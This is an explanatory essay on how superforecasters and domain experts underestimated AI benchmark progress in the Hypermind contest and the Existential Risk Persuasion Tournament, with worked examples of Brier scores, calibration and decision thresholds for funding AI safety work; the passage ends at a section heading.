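# Forecasters' underestimation of AI progress and what it means for using forecasts to judge AI safety strategy

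## Why forecasts are used as feedback on AI safety strategy, and how they are scored

Forecast-based feedback means judging a strategy now by forecasts of what it will lead to, because the outcomes come too late or nobody can observe them. Some funders and researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, use it because they have nothing more direct. They ask people with good forecasting records or expert knowledge how fast AI will improve, how large the dangers are, and which measures would reduce them. In the early 2020s, such groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and people disagree about what that implies.

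A charity that hands out malaria nets can count malaria cases, but a group working to prevent an AI catastrophe has nothing comparable to count. The catastrophe has not happened, and its continued absence would not show that the group's work was effective, because the danger may have been small all along or somebody else may have removed it.

Here is how a forecast is meant to help. Suppose a funder can pay for safeguards that will be ready in three years or for basic research that needs fifteen. It asks a panel when AI will become capable enough for the safeguards to matter. If the panel expects this in 2045, the basic research has time to pay off; if it expects 2030, only the safeguards do. The funder can also ask for the probability of a catastrophe with each programme and without it, and treat the difference as a rough estimate of what the programme is worth. It can't check any of these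 answers in time, so it checks the panel instead, on short-horizon questions, which resolve within about three years. A panel that does well on those gets more trust on the rest. (Whether accuracy carries over from short questions to long ones is itself in dispute.)

Using forecasts as feedback on safety strategy has problems even in principle, several of which appear in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023). If a panel reports a high risk, people may act on the report and reduce the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong because it was useful. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts avoids this, but that question can never resolve once somebody does act. Rewards for accuracy also motivate forecasters less on the largest questions, because a prize would be worth little to them if AI created unimaginable wealth and nothing if it killed them.

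In one fairly well documented case, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, was choosing in 2023 which benchmarks to fund. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, and most at the time tested how well a chatbot answers self-contained questions. The funder could draw on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants who feared AI and those who didn't had given similar forecasts for tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but still disagreed about the danger. They also expected AI systems to come close to full marks on most existing benchmarks within a few years. More tests of the same kind would therefore have settled very little. Open Philanthropy excluded such tests and invited proposals for benchmarks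 of AI agents, which are systems that pursue open-ended tasks with tools such as a web browser. By July 2024 it had granted $25 million.

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says the XPT partly inspired that programme. The comment also mentions commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking and influence on AI companies' safety policies, but most of the details are confidential, and the chief executive declares a stake in the matter. The comment responds to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold. The forecaster estimates that the effective altruism movement, whose donors try to do the most good per dollar, has spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and sees no demonstrably better decisions in return.

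One commenter replied that every grant is already an implicit forecast that the grantee will accomplish something, so the funder may as well state it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a similar point in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people debating AI policy assume that the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely give the probability they are starting from. This seems right as a reason to write forecasts down, since the usual alternative is an unstated forecast, which nobody can score. Deferring to a crowd's forecasts needs a separate argument.

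### Superforecasters, domain experts and the median

The XPT brought together domain experts and superforecasters. Organisers recruit domain experts for their professional knowledge of a question's subject, here usually AI. Superforecasters don't need that knowledge and qualify by their record of accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions.

The label comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Five university-based groups competed, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what the winning group did. More than 2,200 volunteers took part in the first year. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers then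 put the top 2%, sixty people, into five teams of twelve. If the sixty had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they beat every other group by a wide margin. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with an average of 1.8 across participants.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters remained accurate for a second year running and concludes that they are partly discovered and partly created. The researchers selected the best forecasters and grouped them together at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each step contributed. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined almost half a million forecasts from three years of the tournament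 and found that forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. Political experts in an earlier long-run survey had been persistently overconfident, and Moore and colleagues point out that those experts lacked timely and unambiguous feedback. People forecasting what AI will be like in 2040 also lack such feedback. The evidence for superforecasters' skill is strong, but it comes from political questions that mostly resolved within a few months.

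To combine many forecasts into one number, researchers often take the median, which is the middle forecast when all are ranked by size. If five people give an event 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the mean is about 14%, but the median is only 3% because a single extreme answer has little effect on it. *ForecastBench* (2024), a comparison of human and AI forecasters, scored each human group by its median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median in the XPT improved on individual forecasters' accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

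Aggregating forecasts improves accuracy because errors in different directions offset one another, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a thousand forecasters all underestimate progress, their median will too. The median also barely reflects the answer of the person who said 60%, even if that person was the one who understood the situation.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against what happened. Write *p* for the probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happened and *o* = 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is then

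(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A perfect forecast earns 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction earns 1, and an answer of 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. Some researchers, Mellers and colleagues among them, add up the squared errors for "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles every figure. On their scale a 90% forecast earns 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it doesn't; on the scale here, 0.01 and 0.81.

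The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, or log loss, it is −ln *p* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. Lower is again better, but this penalty has no upper limit. It is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

Both rules are proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line to check. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

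*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse. The absolute difference between *p* and *o* doesn't have this property, because anyone who thought an event less likely than not would then get the best expected score by reporting zero.

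For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In the XPT three years earlier, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 | −ln 0.023 ≈ 3.8 |
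| Domain experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 | −ln 0.086 ≈ 2.5 |
| A coin flip, for comparison | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7 |

The two groups have almost equally bad Brier scores. Log loss separates them more because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Log loss may be the better measure for rare and dangerous events, since a 9% risk can justify precautions that a 2% risk does not. However, under log loss, one confident, wrong forecast can dominate a forecaster's average.

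The bottom row shows why these results deserve little weight. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored better than both groups here, but those answers would have been useless. A forecaster who rightly gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them occur, and critics will remember that one. Even for comparing the two groups, the Olympiad result is only modest evidence, favouring the experts' figure by 3.7 to 1.

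### Calibration, and what a run of misses adds

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. For yes-or-no questions, researchers check this by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how many of the events occurred. Mellers and colleagues found their volunteers well calibrated overall, except that when people said they were 100% sure soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration this way takes many questions, because twenty or thirty outcomes are too few to show whether a person's 2% forecasts should have been 5%.

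Forecasting skill depends on resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that won't. A forecaster who gives every event the average rate at which such events occur is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others. Much of the superforecasters' lead in the tournament came from better resolution.

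Forecasters of AI progress often have to predict a number, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date, by giving a spread of values. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that the score will stay below 40, a 50% chance that it will stay below 57, and a 95% chance that it will stay below 80. These values are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of her forecast. The 50th percentile is also called her median, which is different from the median across a crowd of forecasters. If the score turns out to be 80, the outcome is at her 95th percentile, meaning she gave only a 5% chance to a score that high or higher.

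Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes fall evenly across her percentiles. A tenth land below her 10th percentile, half below her median, and a tenth above her 90th. This is what percentiles mean: if 57 is her 50th percentile, half of such outcomes should be lower. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe how to spot miscalibration by plotting a histogram of the percentiles where outcomes fell. Outcomes pile up at both ends if the forecast spreads are too narrow and in the middle if they are too wide, while a systematic bias makes the histogram slope to one side. If forecasters expect too little progress, outcomes will crowd into their top percentiles.

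An underestimate is a forecast whose median lies below the outcome, or a low probability for an event that then happens. One underestimate of a number is not a fault, because half of a calibrated forecaster's medians should be too low. A run of them is harder to attribute to chance. For a calibrated forecaster, ten out of ten independent outcomes would land above the median only once in 1,024 tries, and eight or more would do so about once in 18.

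Those odds hold only if the ten questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. A new generation of language models can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. In the extreme case where one surprise drives all ten outcomes, the chance of ten misses is one in two. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many separate surprises caused the misses, which a count of misses doesn't show. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because of this kind of correlation.

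The forecasters with the best credentials expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred, which raises the question of how much weight forecasts should carry in judging AI safety strategy. On the harshest reading, the miss disqualifies crowd forecasts as a way to judge strategy, because the crowd was wrong about the subject on which the strategy depends. Defenders of forecasting see the same record as evidence that scoring works, because the error came to light only when others could grade the probabilities people had written down, and forecasters can now correct for it. Others see no general bias in the record, only a few linked surprises about one technology.

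## What forecasters predicted in 2021 and 2022, and what happened

People who draw opposite lessons from the underestimates mostly agree on the numbers. These come largely from a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, which began in August 2021, and the XPT, which began in June 2022.

### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up the Hypermind contest to get forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. MATH, which his research group had released earlier that year, consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark, the only one that measured a safety property, tested adversarial robustness on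 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images. It measured how often an image classifier still gives the right answer after someone has slightly altered the picture to fool it.

MATH and MMLU were new and looked very hard. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, recounted in 2023 that computer science undergraduates who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%. The best model when MATH was released solved about 7%. MATH's creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 44% on MMLU, where random guessing earns about 25%.

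For each benchmark, the contest asked participants to predict the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, weighted towards the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's regulars are professional forecasters, whom the platform typically pays under a proper scoring rule. Participants entered a probability distribution for each question, so readers can check how unlikely they considered the actual outcome as well as how far off their central estimate was.

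AI accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress, and he wrote that the crowd's forecasts had changed his mind about how fast AI would improve over the next four years. He found it hard to believe that AI would solve about 80% of the problems by 2028, as it would if the predicted trend continued.

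The first questions resolved on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

On MATH, AI had nearly reached the crowd's 2025 forecast three years early. The forecasters had considered even 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU miss was much smaller in points, but that outcome also fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, the range to which the crowd gave a 90% probability. The other two outcomes fell inside theirs. For a calibrated forecaster, two or more outcomes out of four would land outside such a range about once in twenty tries if the questions were independent. (They weren't quite, since language models set both of the surprising records.)

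The size of the MATH miss, the most quoted figure for the underestimate, was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on the day the question resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the crowd's 12.7% would have been an overestimate. But the crowd would still have underestimated progress the following year, when it forecast 21% and the outcome was 69.6%.

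Adversarial robustness was the only benchmark that improved more slowly than the crowd expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety improved slowly. One image benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the result was less than four points below the forecast. Still, a funder who used this crowd's forecasts to plan safety work would have expected both weaker AI systems and stronger defences than existed a year later.

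The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since $20 pays for very little research. Hypermind's website also capped how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which could have made their intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later estimated a 40% chance that this cap was the reason the MMLU outcome fell outside his 90% interval.

The MATH miss is harder to excuse. Lifland had not run into the cap on that question. He would have given more weight to high scores if the website had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% confident that the outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group was paid a high hourly rate and used a tool that let them enter any distribution. The 50.3%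 that AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### The second year

Hypermind collected new forecasts for June 2023. These closed on 14 August 2022, six weeks after Minerva, so the forecasters knew about the first year's surprise. By June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU at 86.4%, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics held the record on MATH at 69.6%.

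The forecasters did better on MATH, where the outcome fell within their range, but they missed badly again on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes the MMLU result as far outside their predicted distribution, although this time they were looking less than eleven months ahead. Steinhardt had criticised the forecast before the outcome was known. In July 2022, when the crowd's median was 72.5%, he pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give about 74.2%. The median therefore implied that AI developers would do slightly worse after a whole year than they could by combining two published results.

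Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one, got both the MATH and MMLU scores about right. Steinhardt judged its July 2022 forecasts to be well calibrated on both. He ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of his own forecasts from the same month, and Hypermind last, even though Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Two questions are too few for the ranking to mean much, but Metaculus's success shows that it was possible to foresee the June 2023 scores from public information.

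The ranking is now part of the standard account. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats it and calls the people who came last "Hypermind superforecasters". Planned Obsolescence also calls them superforecasters. Both use the term more loosely than the XPT, whose superforecasters qualified through the tournaments that Mellers and colleagues studied or through similar later ones. Lifland, whom Steinhardt had called a superforecaster, replied that he wasn't one in the trademarked sense. The Hypermind result is therefore evidence about generalist forecasters working for small prizes on one platform, while the evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense comes from the XPT.

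### How the XPT worked

The XPT had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses these figures, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. The institute found the experts by advertising and by contacting academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

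The experts who signed up for the XPT were not typical of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Another reader gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Claims that "experts" beat superforecasters on AI in the XPT therefore refer to a self-selected group that probably took advanced AI more seriously than most of their colleagues did.

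The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote a document giving the strongest argument for its median forecast, the best reasons for going higher or lower, and its members' main disagreements. The figures Williams gives for the main tournament are group medians from the final stage.

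There were 59 questions, though the institute counts 172, presumably because many asked for forecasts at several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050. The institute could pay people for accuracy on the near dates, but 2050 was too far away for that, so it also tried two other rewards. One was a bonus for written arguments that persuaded other participants, with the aim of making them more accurate. The other was a bonus for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast. This second bonus could be paid at once, and the institute was testing whether people who are good at such predictions are also more reliable about the distant future. But the bonus rewards knowing what the group thinks, and the group's forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong.

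Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

Those conditions may partly explain why so few people changed their minds about the largest questions. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, despite the rewards for good arguments.

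Forecasts on AI benchmarks did move, though, because news arrived during the tournament. The first-stage forecasts came in around July 2022, just as Google published Minerva, which raised the best score on the MATH benchmark by more than forty points, to about 50%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, so they gave about a 5% chance to a further gain of five points or more in two years. This was most likely because they hadn't heard about Minerva, but Steinhardt, who reports these figures, says some of them may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had seen the news.

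By the final stage in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. The XPT's participants had the chance to learn from the first Hypermind miss before making their final forecasts. One cited Steinhardt's contest in the written arguments and called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

### What the XPT forecasters got wrong about AI

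By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on their accuracy. Four of the AI results drew the most attention. Three concern benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. The fourth is the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

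| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows seem to show the probabilities that forecasters gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes them only as the probabilities assigned to the achieved outcomes. They can't be the probabilities of the exact scores, because a forecaster who spreads her belief over a scale from 0 to 100 will rarely give any exact score more than a few percent. The Olympiad row shows the probability that AI would win gold by 2025, since the institute had asked when AI would first do so.

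On that reading, the figures in the table place the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY outcomes at about the superforecasters' 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles, and the Olympiad gold at about their 98th percentile for speed. The experts' percentiles are roughly 79, 75, 57 and 91. All eight are above 50, so both groups underestimated progress on all four questions.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts' error was mild and the superforecasters' was serious. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was almost exactly right, and a calibrated forecaster should expect misses as large as theirs on MATH and MMLU about one time in four or five. Only the Olympiad result should have surprised them much. Three of the four outcomes fell in the top tenth of the superforecasters' probability distributions.

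The XPT misses were also smaller than the first Hypermind miss. In August 2023, Steinhardt used the latest Metaculus forecasts to guess how the XPT forecasts of 2024 scores would turn out. Metaculus then gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 25% chance that the MATH score would. The figures in the table seem to show that neither did, although both came close.

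QuALITY is the weakest of the four as evidence of a general underestimate, because another crowd overestimated progress on the test's harder questions. Lifland (2022) asked about these on Metaculus in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*. The crowd of 36 forecasters predicted 80.6 by January 2025, and the result was 69.7. The two forecasting questions may have counted scores under different rules, so it isn't safe to compare the groups directly.

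Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed machine learning experts in 2016 and again in mid-2022, asking when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence describes the 2016 answers as reasonably well calibrated. Progress was slower than the experts had expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. The 2022 answers were worse. Respondents thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class, or answering simple factual questions better than an expert could. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The survey covered the field as a whole, whereas the XPT's experts were a self-selected group, so the XPT experts' fairly good record on benchmarks probably shouldn't be generalised to AI researchers.

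In 2022 Steinhardt guessed, mostly from hallway conversations, that his colleagues would do worse than the Hypermind crowd. A year later he found that the XPT's experts had done better than the crowd. He suggested this might be because people forecast more carefully when they have to write down numbers and can earn some money for being right.

### Climate technology and overall accuracy

AI wasn't the only technology in the XPT. Both groups also forecast two climate technologies, and here they expected too much progress:

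| Measure for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, which are larger relative errors than any in the benchmark forecasts.

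In both fields, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect more of the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. If so, the experts' greater accuracy on AI benchmarks reflects their optimism at least as much as their knowledge. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they make it risky to conclude from the AI questions alone that experts forecast new technology better than superforecasters do.

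Over all 38 resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both were far ahead of a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. That would put a typical member of this sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. (Individual participants still failed to beat simple rules such as assuming no change, and those who were more accurate did not hold systematically different views about long-run risk.)

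The superforecasters and the experts could tie overall even though the experts did clearly better on AI, because the four headline AI results were only a small part of what the institute scored. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events, such as attacks with biological weapons, that didn't happen. Someone who gives such an event a 1% chance and someone who gives it 3% both earn nearly perfect Brier scores, so these questions hardly separate the two groups. They also reward people for expecting little to change, the habit that most hurt the superforecasters' AI forecasts. The overall tie is therefore weak evidence about which group to consult on the speed of AI progress. The experts did better on all four AI questions, although several of those results depended on some of the same advances in language models.

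The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Both groups also forecast the cost of the most expensive training run, the computation that produces a new AI model. Their medians for 2030 were between $100 million and $180 million. The experts had started much higher and lowered their estimates after talking with the superforecasters. By the summer of 2023, Planned Obsolescence was already predicting a run of more than $1 billion by 2025.

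## The case that the miss disqualifies crowd forecasts as a judge of strategy

Some people who work on AI safety conclude from this record that superforecasters' views about AI should hardly change anyone's mind. They argue that superforecasters proved themselves on geopolitics, which is a poor test of judgement about AI, and that many people in the XPT knew little about the technology. They also think underestimating AI progress is the worst kind of error to make here, because a plan for making AI safe depends heavily on how soon AI becomes dangerous.

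*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* mainly argues that forecasting has produced little of use. The objection here goes further, because if a crowd expects much slower progress than occurs, a funder who trusts it may pay for the wrong work and do worse than if they had ignored it.

### Whether skill at geopolitics carries over to AI

Critics say that superforecasters on AI meet none of the conditions that justify accepting someone's conclusion without being able to check it. Such trust can be reasonable if the person has a record of being right about the subject, or belongs to a profession that reliably weeds out people who are wrong, as mathematics does. It can also be reasonable if their arguments have held up whenever anyone could test them, or if they are much cleverer than everyone else in the discussion.

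Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on all four of the XPT's headline AI questions, and their earlier record of accuracy came mostly from questions about things like elections and wars. Critics who have discussed AI with superforecasters describe them as sensible people who don't know much about it and who rely on base rates, or how often similar events have happened in the past.

Base rates work well when people agree on which past cases are similar. To forecast whether a prime minister will leave office this year, a forecaster can count how often prime ministers in similar trouble have left. With AI, people mostly disagree about which comparison to use. If advanced AI is like other new technologies, the base rate for human extinction is close to zero, since no technology has caused it. If it is more like the arrival of a cleverer species, the precedents are worse. A superforecaster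 who starts from the first comparison has already taken a side in that disagreement, and practice at counting precedents doesn't help in choosing between the two.

Erich Grunewald, who works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities but was writing for himself, made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks expertise matters more for forecasting AI than for geopolitics, partly because clear base rates are harder to find for AI. He adds that most people have gained a passable understanding of geopolitics from news and books, but until recently few understood AI that well. AI is also very technical, and the forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the politics of 2040 will still involve states, leaders and armies.

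Questions range from those suited to superforecasters, such as geopolitics, to those better left to specialists, such as the best move in a chess position. It is unclear where AI falls in this range. The XPT results suggest that benchmark scores are some way towards the chess end, but Metaculus's success with the June 2023 scores shows that a crowd can forecast benchmarks well at least sometimes.

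Forecasting danger may depend more on geopolitical judgment than forecasting capability does. To kill a large part of humanity, AI would probably have to win a struggle against governments and armies, and people who build language models have no special knowledge of how such a struggle would go. A superforecaster who misjudges when AI will reach some level of ability might therefore still be a reasonable judge of how states would respond. This limits the argument about expertise, but it doesn't make forecasts of timing more reliable.

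### What participants saw in the XPT

Peter McCluskey took part in the XPT as a superforecaster and described it the following year in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had apparently chosen experts who had published something respectable on catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biology. He expected the experts' forecasts to beat random guesses, "but maybe not by a large margin". He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and doubted that the organisers had enough money or prestige to attract the best ones.

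Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. McCluskey could see why, since anyone who followed the subject through headlines would have seen 75 years of inflated promises, with AI always about thirty years away. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than some people had predicted. McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. His main success was with a participant who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for reasoning about causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

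Participants had little time for more conversations like that one. The organisers asked them to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He concluded that most of the changes of mind in the tournament may have been "the blind leading the blind".

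The AI experts were also outnumbered. According to McCluskey, 27 of them answered the question about human extinction from AI, along with 88 superforecasters and 44 experts in other fields. He suspected this created mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. One biology expert later recalled having little to contribute on AI and going along with everyone else's predictions. Taking the median does little to correct for forecasters copying each other.

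In at least one case, discussion may have made a forecast worse. The AI experts' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2030 began at $10 billion and ended at $180 million. McCluskey's own forecast was $12 billion. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, but Grunewald cites an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-4, released in early 2023, had already cost around $60 million. That estimate is very uncertain, and Grunewald also points out that low forecasts tend to fail earlier, because a high forecast can't fail until its deadline. If a company spends several billion dollars on a run by 2030, four months of discussion will have moved the experts away from the right answer.

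The organisers found it puzzling that the two sides had not converged. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, thought McCluskey's account was enough to explain it. He thought most of the experts and superforecasters didn't know much about AI, and that many questions missed the outcomes people care about. In his view, the people who are best at predicting AI progress mostly work at the leading AI companies, and what they know is either a trade secret or dangerous to publish. This is a more serious criticism than McCluskey's, because it implies that even a much better public tournament would lack the most useful information. But outsiders can't easily check it, and it comes from an employee of one of those companies.

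These are personal recollections, and McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. One expert, by contrast, reported persuading quite a few participants to take the risks more seriously. Another participant agreed with McCluskey that the discussion was shallow, but thought the people worried about AI were the ones with only a surface understanding of machine learning. The complaint that participants knew too little is more credible because it came from both sides. But if the worried participants were also ill-informed, better information wouldn't necessarily have moved everyone towards their position.

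### When a wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision

Even a bad forecast does no harm if a good one would have led to the same decision. Here is an example with invented numbers. A funder can pay for one of two programmes. The quick programme is worth 1 whatever happens. The slow programme is worth 2 if powerful AI comes late and 0 if it comes early, because the work won't be finished in time. If *p* is the probability that powerful AI comes early, the slow programme has an expected value of

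2(1 − *p*),

which is greater than 1 only while *p* is below 50%.

| Chance of early arrival | Quick programme | Slow programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.96 | Slow |
| 5% | 1 | 1.90 | Slow |
| 9% | 1 | 1.82 | Slow |
| 60% | 1 | 0.80 | Quick |

Suppose a crowd forecasts a 5% chance and the true chance is 60%. The funder chooses the slow programme, expecting a value of 1.90, but its true expected value is 0.80, less than the quick programme's. If the crowd forecasts 2% and the true chance is 9%, the funder still makes the right choice, even though the forecast is too low by a factor of more than four.

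The second error is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and domain experts on the Olympiad gold medal. In this example, it wouldn't matter which group the funder listened to. A change from 5% to 60% is far larger, but crowds have made errors on that scale, as the Hypermind forecasters did on MATH in 2022.

The 50% threshold depends on the values I gave the programmes. If the slow programme is worth *v* when AI comes late, it is the better choice while *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*. With *v* = 10, it is better up to 90%, so even the error from 5% to 60% would not change the choice. With *v* = 1.05, the threshold is just under 5%, so the difference between 2% and 9% would change it. Critics of crowd forecasts are right that strategy depends on timing, but whether a particular error matters depends on how close the forecast was to the threshold.

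The loss also grows with the true chance of fast progress, *p*. In the original example, the expected loss from wrongly choosing the slow programme is 2*p* − 1, which is only 0.2 when *p* is 60% but 0.9 when it is 95%. It is therefore dangerous for a funder to rely on a crowd that is confident of slow progress when fast progress is nearly certain.

### A capability error inside a risk estimate

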